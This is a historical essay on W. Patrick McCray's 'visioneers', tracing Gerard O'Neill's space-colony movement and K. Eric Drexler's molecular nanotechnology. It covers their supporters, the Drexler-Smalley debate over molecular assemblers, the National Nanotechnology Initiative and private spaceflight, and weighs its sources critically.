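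The L5 Society was small but active. McCray says it never had more than about 5,000 members, most of them single men and more than two-thirds of them under thirty-five. In 1979 and 1980 they campaigned against the United Nations Moon Treaty because they feared that its description of space resources as a "common heritage" would discourage anyone from mining them. The National Space Society counts the campaign among L5's best successes, but it is not a neutral judge, since L5 later merged into it.

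### The argument in *CoEvolution Quarterly*

The best public debate about O'Neill's plan took place in Brand's magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which had a circulation of about 17,000. Brand devoted twenty-six pages to space colonies in autumn 1975, then invited well-known people and ordinary readers to respond. CoEvolution Quarterly's *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies* records that slightly more of the invited writers opposed the colonies than supported them. Of the 170 readers who wrote in, 122 were enthusiastic, nearly all of them college students. The count is poor evidence of what other readers thought, because the respondents chose to write and made up only about 1 per cent of the circulation.

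Wendell Berry, the poet and farmer, made the most thorough attack. He thought the colonies, which O'Neill presented as a new departure, were a conventional idea that revived the old faith in progress through expansion. He argued that people become more destructive when they believe resources are abundant, as Americans had on the western frontier. He also objected to the repeated appeals to technical reviews by O'Neill's side, pointing out that strip mining and fire-bombing would pass such a review too, so passing one does not show that a project is worth doing. This is a good reply to anyone who treats feasibility as a reason to build, but it does not show that colonies would be harmful. Berry's comparison with the frontier is also weak in one respect, because nobody lives on the Moon.

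Berry also thought O'Neill sounded like a salesman. In a letter to Brand in April 1976, printed in *The Debate Sharpens*, he complained that the enthusiasts never foresaw a problem without "foreseeing a more than adequate answer". O'Neill described the same habit as a strength, telling *Omni* that when people raised questions, he would "go off and think about them and find solutions". But he also told Brand that no decent scientist likes to make promises, and he named subjects that still needed serious research, including small-scale farming in a closed system.

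That subject worried the microbiologist Lynn Margulis, although she thought colonies were worth investigating. She wrote that supplying every organism with what it needs and removing its waste at the right time is "easy to say but perhaps incredibly complex to realize". She wanted ecologists to join O'Neill's group and "help stop the handwaving". Her criticism was more useful to him than Berry's because it identified engineering he had not done. His strongest calculations were about steel, rotation and launching, but a colony of 10,000 people would also need a working ecosystem.

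### Business and the military

By the early 1980s O'Neill's supporters disagreed about what space was for. Some went into business. James Bennett, an L5 member with libertarian views, helped found a private rocket company that made its first successful launch in 1984. Others looked to the armed forces. Reason recounts that a growing number of L5 members came to think military spending could open space to settlers, as army forts had helped open the American West. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham recruited heavily among them for his missile-defence campaign, according to the encyclopedia article *L5 Society*. He called the campaign High Frontier, the title of O'Neill's book.

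In 1974 O'Neill suggested that space colonies might make war less likely, and cited the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from space as a reason for hope. Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of McCray's book, concludes that conflicts over business and the military splintered the movement. Members who wanted to live in space could still disagree about who should pay for it, and once the colonies began to look distant, they had little else left to discuss.

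### Drexler's route from solar sails to molecules

As an undergraduate at MIT, Drexler sought out O'Neill and attended the 1974 Princeton conference. He became O'Neill's research assistant, worked on the mass driver and later joined L5's board. He also wrote papers on asteroid mining and on solar sails, which are huge, extremely thin metal films that sunlight would push through space. His interest in making such films led him to think about manufacturing on a very small scale.

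Drexler's vision began from the fact that the same atoms can make very different things. In the opening of his 1986 book, reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he contrasts coal with diamonds and cancer with healthy tissue, and attributes the differences to the arrangement of their atoms. People who could arrange atoms as they liked could make almost anything cheaply and with little waste, and perhaps repair living cells.

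Drexler (1981) first set out the engineering in a short paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Molecular engineering*. Chipmakers were working from the top down, carving ever smaller features into blocks of material that contained vast numbers of atoms. Drexler proposed to work from the bottom up, as cells do. Cells already contain molecular versions of many machine parts, such as the reversible rotary motor that helps bacteria swim. If engineers could design new proteins, they could build simple machines from them.

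The obvious objection was that chemists could not yet predict how a natural protein would fold, and a protein's shape determines what it does. Drexler replied that an engineer needs only to find some proteins that fold reliably, not to understand them all. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ usable designs would remain. Good designs could therefore be plentiful but still too rare to find by chance, so Drexler also needed rules for designing stable proteins. He suggested some, such as placing electric charges and chemical cross-links where they would hold the chain in shape. In a 1988 note, he reported that protein design had progressed substantially compared with the prediction of natural folds.

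Protein machines would work only in water and at moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted to use them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, with atoms bonded in three dimensions. These machines could work in a near-vacuum or at extreme temperatures, and could hold molecules in place while forcing new bonds to form. He argued that anyone who denied that such machines could be built had to believe that protein design would never work, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build the better ones.

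Drexler also did not accept that cells would already use such machines if they were possible. He wrote that evolution can only produce what can be built in small steps, and that nobody concludes from the lack of wheeled animals that wheels are useless.

The step from protein machines to stiff ones is the weakest part of Drexler's argument. Cells show that protein machinery is possible, but not that a general-purpose machine could build with stiff materials in a vacuum. Drexler acknowledged that he was arguing by analogy, not by mathematical proof. He also gave no budget or timetable, so he avoided the kind of error O'Neill made about launch prices, but critics had fewer numbers to check.

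### *Engines of Creation* and the Foresight Institute

*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought these ideas to a general audience and sold more than 100,000 copies. The book centred on the assembler, a molecular device similar to an industrial robot arm, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place and could copy itself. The book also covered artificial intelligence, life extension and space settlement, and Drexler called one chapter "The Limits to Growth". He also discussed dangers, including grey goo.

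Drexler's detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. In it he analysed possible molecular machines and, according to the nanotechnology company Zyvex, concluded that no known physical law ruled them out. The Association of American Publishers named it the year's best book in computer science. McCray attributes this to Drexler's strong support among people in computing, who often used simulations to study devices that nobody could build.

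For six years the public knew Drexler mainly through a popular book that had much less engineering in it than his later technical book. O'Neill published his technical article first, and his popular book came more than two years later. McCray requires a visioneer to do both design and promotion but does not say which should come first. The order probably matters to other scientists, who are likely to judge a colleague by whatever they read first.

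Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. They recruited first from the space movement and then from Silicon Valley's software firms. John Walker of Autodesk, which made computer-aided design software, had a business motive for being a patron, since engineers would need software to design molecular machines. Mitch Kapor, a founder of the software company Lotus, also gave money. Bennett, who had moved from L5 to working on rockets and now helped to launch Foresight, recalled that a typical donor was a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his company went public and who gave Foresight a few thousand. Peterson thought such people liked the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits".

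Foresight's founders wanted to avoid L5's troubles. Bennett said that they learned from L5 and the Space Studies Institute but did not copy them, and wanted an organisation that was less of a mass movement. Foresight held technical conferences, the first major one at Stanford in 1989, and by 1993 it was offering prizes for research. This kept professional scientists in contact with Drexler's supporters for some years. But because Foresight depended on software money, it also tended to attract people who already thought of matter as something to program, and who were perhaps not well placed to find faults in the chemistry.

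### *Omni*

*Omni* gave both movements a much larger audience than their own newsletters could. Its monthly circulation passed a million in the early 1980s, about sixty times that of *CoEvolution Quarterly* in 1975. It interviewed O'Neill, covered the new private rocket companies and, in 1986, ran a cover story on Drexler's ideas. In a review for the National Space Society's magazine, Brusso (2013) recalls that these ideas appeared between advertisements for Mensa, the Rosicrucians and Heathkit computers.

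*Omni* covered space colonies, molecular machines and life extension, so a regular reader would have found most of the subjects in *Engines of Creation* familiar. Cooper reports that McCray considers the magazine a powerful influence in spreading visioneers' ideas. That is plausible for Drexler, whose cover story appeared in the same year as his book. O'Neill was already a television celebrity by 1977, so *Omni* can at most have helped to keep his ideas before the public. Circulation figures don't measure how many readers believed the articles or acted on them.

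### What the pairing can and cannot show

*UC Santa Barbara History Professor's Book Elucidates, Celebrates 'Visioneers'* (Leachman, 2013) describes the fates of O'Neill and Drexler as following the same course a decade apart. One reason is that many of the same people were involved. Drexler, Peterson and Bennett all came from the space movement. Brand, who had publicised O'Neill, wrote favourably about Drexler and joined Foresight's board. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom O'Neill described in 1975 as "quite enthusiastic" about space colonies, submitted Drexler's 1981 paper to the *Proceedings*.

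Drexler also used methods that had worked for O'Neill. Both men argued that their technologies were possible under known science. Each published in a respected journal, then wrote a popular book and helped set up a non-profit institute that relied on private donors. McCray shows convincingly that people learned how to run such a campaign by promoting space colonies, even though the colonies were never built.

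But this continuity makes the two cases weaker evidence about visioneers in general. Drexler's career may have resembled O'Neill's because he had learned from O'Neill, not because people with grand technical visions usually behave this way. Both men also worked in the United States, drew much of their support from California and reacted to the same fear of limits. A historian would need cases from other countries and periods to tell which parts of the pattern depended on that setting.

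McCray also chose two people who became famous. Engineers who designed and promoted a radical future without attracting a following would be harder to find, but without them it is impossible to tell how much combining design with promotion improves anyone's chances of attracting one. It is also unclear how much the engineering contributed to O'Neill's fame. Brand wrote in *Space Colonies* that Don Davis's painting of a colony's interior, with its river and clouds, had inspired more belief and more anger than anything else connected with the idea.

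## Why visioneers were marginalized and what influence they had

O'Neill and Drexler were famous, but they got little support from other scientists. In *California Dreamin'*, McCray writes that visioneers worked largely outside the system of grants and patronage that funds most American science. Their money came from venture capitalists, rich entrepreneurs, private foundations, curious citizens and grassroots groups. Some preferred this because they could explore without oversight or peer review, though others wanted the legitimacy of federal money and could not get it. O'Neill received some NASA funding, but in Leachman's account a sceptical government would not pay for what people came to see as a fantasy.

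Working outside peer review only partly explains why the visioneers were marginalized. O'Neill began his campaign while editors were still rejecting his papers, so his position outside the journals was partly a result of his low standing rather than the cause of it. Drexler did publish in journals, and by 2003 he could cite his papers in the *Proceedings*, in an annual review of biophysics and in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. But he did no traditional laboratory research, and McCray thinks this and all the publicity made him controversial.

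### Leary, *Outland* and grey goo

Visioneers wanted a large following but could not choose who joined it. Timothy Leary left prison in 1976 and began promoting his SMI²LE programme with help from a small Berkeley group called the Network. According to Cooper, Leary also had strong ties with high-ranking members of the L5 Society. O'Neill kept his distance from Leary. McCray writes in his op-ed that O'Neill had to explain how his own ideas, which were based on physics and engineering, differed from Leary's.

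O'Neill was also angry about *Outland*, a 1981 film with Sean Connery as a marshal called O'Niel. Cooper describes the setting as a colony like O'Neill's, but the film takes place in a mining complex on Io, one of Jupiter's moons. O'Neill had been arguing against settlements of that kind since 1969, so anyone who knew his ideas only from the film would have thought he supported them.

McCray told Cooper that such co-option was "probably inevitable", because people who seek attention for an idea have to accept that others will copy, change and distort it. He thought O'Neill took this better than Drexler did, perhaps because nanotechnology involved "real funding". There is little sign that O'Neill lost any important support because of Leary. His plan relied on launch prices about a tenth of the real ones, so it would have been in trouble even without Leary.

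The fear of grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines that multiply out of control, did Drexler more harm. If every machine copies itself once per generation, their number doubles each time, and one machine becomes about a billion after thirty generations. If they could feed on ordinary matter and nobody could stop them, they might destroy whole ecosystems. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the danger famous in *Wired* in April 2000 and called for a moratorium on research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought a similar fear to a wider public in 2002.

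Drexler's first book contributed more to these scenarios than he has acknowledged. He has called them popular fantasies that grew out of "a few quite different statements" in the book, but in its chapter "Engines of Destruction" he wrote that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, from his own Foresight Institute, gives the picture "that Drexler himself painted" as a major reason why many scientists did not take his proposal seriously.

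Drexler has a better complaint about what happened afterwards. By 1992 he had replaced the swarms of assemblers with small factories with molecular parts, but the public kept discussing the swarms. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he regretted not describing the factories sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. He thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology, not an accident.

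### Drexler's critics

*Engines of Creation* brought Drexler extensive press coverage in the late 1980s, but hardly any public technical criticism. *Whole Earth Review* finally printed a critique by Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, with a rebuttal by Drexler. In its introduction, the magazine called earlier public critiques of the science "nonexistent". The delay probably hurt Drexler, because his admirers had four years to get used to thinking the engineering was sound.

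Much of the later criticism targeted the admirers. In an earlier journal article, *Will Small be Beautiful?*, McCray (2005) reports that one critic suggested in *Science* in 1991 that the subject be called "nanoreligion". The chemist David E. H. Jones (not the physicist Richard Jones) thought that nanotechnology belonged in a "freak-show" of optimistic forecasting until its enthusiasts answered the scientific questions. In 1997 an interviewee in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* described the community as "a fan club". A reader complained to the Foresight Institute that a *Scientific American* writer had compared people at one of the institute's conferences to acolytes, and nanotechnology to a cargo cult.

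None of this is evidence about chemistry, but some critics worried that Drexler's claims took attention, and possibly money, from people doing experiments.

Drexler was not yet an outcast. In June 1992 he told a Senate subcommittee chaired by an enthusiastic Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient. When Gore asked what to expect by 2010, Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast research would progress. Mainstream researchers also kept coming to hear about the subject. At a conference that MIT Technology Review described in 1999, more than 120 of about 300 registrants came from academic or government laboratories. In his lunchtime speech there, Drexler harshly attacked his critics.

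### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

By then a rival programme was well advanced. Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted the government to fund nanotechnology without the exaggerated claims. Official definitions came to cover research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, which included much existing chemistry, physics and materials science. Roco helped organise a workshop in 1997 to compare American work with that of other countries, and in March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million.

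The chemist Richard Smalley was perhaps the most persuasive witness when a House committee considered nanotechnology that June. He had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon-60, a molecule shaped like a football. He told the committee that the field was "intrinsically small science", so the money would go to many individual researchers instead of one or two giant laboratories. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Congress approved about $465 million for it that autumn, 72 per cent more than the government had spent the year before. In 2003 President Bush signed an act authorising another $3.7 billion over four years.

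Officials promoted the initiative with promises borrowed from Drexler. In 1998 Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, told Congress about self-repairing manufactured objects, an idea that McCray says came "straight from Drexler's writings". But in *California Dreamin'* McCray writes that the planners "largely ignored" Drexler's contributions. In 2004 The New Atlantis claimed that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, not in stain-proof trousers. Some years later it reported that no federal research money had gone to his kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments the National Research Council had recommended in 2006.

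The initiative's advocates co-opted Drexler's vision, but it was only one of several selling points. McCray's 2005 article shows that they also warned about Japan, which had pledged some $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991. One participant called the support of industry, especially semiconductor companies, a "critical factor". Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research facilities in states such as his own, Mississippi. Advocates could have made a respectable case to Congress without mentioning self-repairing objects.

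According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley and the initiative's leaders rejected Drexler's vision because Joy's article made them fear for their funding. The dates only partly support this, because Roco had planned a programme of conventional research at least a year before the article came out. McCray also found no direct evidence that Joy influenced the debate in Congress. Fear of losing funding may well have hardened opinion later. In 2003 Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support, and Drexler quoted him as urging people not to let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology.

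### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Smalley attacked the assembler in "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", published in *Scientific American* in September 2001. According to the article's subtitle, Drexler's tiny robots will "never" arrive. Smalley had two main objections. To control a chemical reaction, a robot would have to hold every atom involved, but its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. The atoms being held would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

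Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. Baum introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers to handle single atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, don't need such fingers either.

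Smalley focused on the enzymes. He agreed that they do precise chemistry, but argued that they need water and that nothing in biology can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. A robot that relied on enzymes could therefore never build a radio or a laser. If Drexler had in mind something that was as selective as an enzyme but worked without water, Smalley asked him to explain this "vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

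Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would carry the molecules and keep them apart until the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could do some of what a solvent or catalyst normally does. He claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, such a device could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the calculations.

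Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Describing the positions of twenty atoms takes sixty numbers, three for each atom. A rigid arm controls at most six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce a reaction, but not the one the engineer wanted, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through all sixty dimensions. Drexler had already answered that most of the atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nobody has to control them separately, and that an engineer can avoid reactions that go wrong. Smalley replied that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "a very, very short list".

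Drexler and Smalley's real disagreement was over how long that list of reactions was, and neither man settled it. Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water was much weaker. Industry already makes silicon and diamond without water, although not by placing molecules one at a time. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim. But he gave Smalley no list of reactions, and his statement that the analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny" was no substitute for an experiment.

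Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had just read thirty essays by Houston pupils, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying robots were possible. This may have been a good reason to speak out, but it had no bearing on whether an assembler could work.

### Is McCray too kind to Drexler?

McCray concludes that Drexler and Smalley largly talked past one another. Mody cites this conclusion as his example of McCray going easier on the visioneers than on the Club of Rome. McCray is right about the first three letters, where they mostly argued about fingers and enzymes that Drexler did not propose to use, but wrong about the end of the exchange, where they disagreed about a definite question in chemistry.

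But Mody goes too far in treating Smalley's case as being as damning as the one against *The Limits to Growth*, because it left that question open. In *California Dreamin'* McCray says historians should judge technological enthusiasts in the context of their time, not by their success. This is a reasonable defence of his approach to Drexler, but the Club of Rome should be judged in the same way.

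Jones complains more broadly on Soft Machines that McCray's account of how scientists used Drexler's vision to raise money, then removed Drexler from the field, is very close to Drexler's own. He also finds it almost entirely centred on the United States and too much about a personal quarrel. He thinks it overlooks serious scientific problems and the many disciplines that produced nanotechnology. Jones admits that he may be oversensitive because he put a lot of effort into his own scientific critique.

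In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he says people will be able to make molecular machines, since cells are full of them. But the machines in cells are floppy, and the molecules around them constantly jostle them. They do not work like small versions of factory machinery, so they are only limited evidence that Drexler's stiff gears and conveyors would work.

According to Roger Malina's review in *Leonardo*, McCray explains Drexler's failure by contrasting two ideas of science. Drexler followed the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should propose bold theories and try to refute them. Smalley's chemists behaved more as the historian Thomas Kuhn described, extending established results step by step. This explanation does not depend on anyone having suppressed Drexler, and his letters fit it. He told Smalley that the weakness of the attack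 might make people suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism, as though a design were valid until someone refuted it, whereas most chemists would have expected him to make something first.

Jones sees some truth in this, but asks why no talented group anywhere in the world had taken up the vision and made it work. Science is competitive, and success would have made such a group famous whatever Smalley thought. McCray's 2005 article does little to answer this, because it mentions research in Japan and Europe mainly as a spur to American spending. Drexler could reply that molecular manufacturing needs a large, coordinated engineering programme, which no single laboratory could run. A European group might also have found funding no easier to get than an American one. Harper, in *Cargo Cult Science*, recalls academics at a business forum in Spain berating a speaker for showing a picture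 of a desktop nanofactory.

That anecdote still supports Jones more than Drexler, since scientists in Spain had no American budget to protect, and the first steps towards molecular manufacturing could be taken in an ordinary laboratory. Around 2022, *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, still described assembling things atom by atom as a future goal. The lack of success suggests that many capable people looked at the idea and decided to work on something else. It doesn't prove that Drexler was wrong, particularly as the United States never funded the experiments its own advisers wanted.

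### Visioneers and the edge of the possible

McCray argues that visioneers can matter even if their plans fail. He compares innovation to an ecosystem in which universities, corporations, investors and patent lawyers are the most visible inhabitants, and visioneers live in the gaps between them. He told Leachman that visioneers "help set the boundaries of what might be possible". In his account, mainstream scientists then either object that the thing cannot be done or go to the boundary to see what they can do. Mody finds this argument compelling despite his complaints.

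McCray counts both agreement and ridicule as evidence of influence. By that standard, any visioneer who got attention was influential. A better test is whether a visioneer led anyone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

The best evidence of Drexler's influence comes from Smalley, who wrote to Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". The letter began with an apology, so Smalley may have been generous, and his discovery of carbon-60 came years before he read the book. Even so, he had no reason to help Drexler's reputation, and he became one of the initiative's most effective advocates.

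McCray concedes that nanoscale research would exist without Drexler, and the history in his 2005 article supports this. The National Science Foundation had funded a facility for making very small structures at Cornell since 1978. Two IBM researchers in Zurich shared a Nobel Prize in 1986 for a microscope that could image individual atoms, and in 1990 others at IBM used 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. None of this work depended on Drexler's assembler. McCray credits Drexler with bringing the subject to policy makers' attention, as the "vanguard" of a wave that led to support for more conventional research. Gore's hearing and Lane's testimony make this plausible, but nobody can say how much smaller the budget would have been without Drexler.

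McCray relies on private spaceflight as evidence of O'Neill's influence. In 2004 *SpaceShipOne*, which Burt Rutan designed and the Microsoft billionaire Paul Allen paid for, made the first privately funded human spaceflight and won a $10 million prize. O'Neill had a direct connection to it through James Bennett, whom he had helped to inspire. Bennett went from the L5 Society into the rocket business, and McCray reports that motor technology from his company was eventually used in *SpaceShipOne*. Several more private space companies then set up near Rutan's in the California desert.

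Jones is unimpressed by *SpaceShipOne*, pointing out that it repeated what Joseph Walker had done in 1963 in the X-15, a government rocket plane. Within ten years of Walker's flight, the United States had put twelve men on the Moon, whereas about ten years after *SpaceShipOne*, its successor still had technical problems and "a very impressive marketing operation". Jones blames the small-state politics of the visioneers and their backers, which he thinks has left society unable to carry out big projects. His criticism applies better to many of O'Neill's followers than to O'Neill, who expected the state to pay for the first colony.

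The X-15 comparison shows that *SpaceShipOne* was not a technical breakthrough. But McCray's argument is about what people think is possible, and before 2004 nobody had seen a private company send a person into space. The Space Review's *That Kitty Hawk moment* compares the flights to the Wright brothers' first flight for this reason, though it says the significance of *SpaceShipOne*'s flights was still unclear.

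SpaceX has since achieved more than *SpaceShipOne*'s successor, *SpaceShipTwo*, which began commercial flights in 2023, still only to the edge of space. SpaceX has carried astronauts into orbit since 2020, which goes well beyond anything the X-15 did. But it depended heavily on NASA contracts in its early years, so its success can hardly be credited to small government. Cooper also named Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company, as an heir to O'Neill's movement. A blockchain firm bought it in 2018, before it had mined anything, and nobody has built a space colony.

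McCray has doubts about the visioneers' ambitions. He told Leachman that they look for "the one thing that's going to fix the problem" and swing for a "grand slam home run". He thought this was perhaps not the best way to deal with society's problems, and that it might be better to hit singles. According to Distillations, he suggests cultivating a diverse group of problem solvers instead of relying on one type.

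In such a group, a visioneer can be wrong about the grand solution without doing much damage, because other people decide what to fund. Congress could admire Drexler's ideas and pay for something else. That protection is weaker when the visioneer is rich. Malina notes that internet billionaires now fund visioneers and sometimes become visioneers themselves. A billionaire can start work on a plan for Mars without first persuading a Senate subcommittee.
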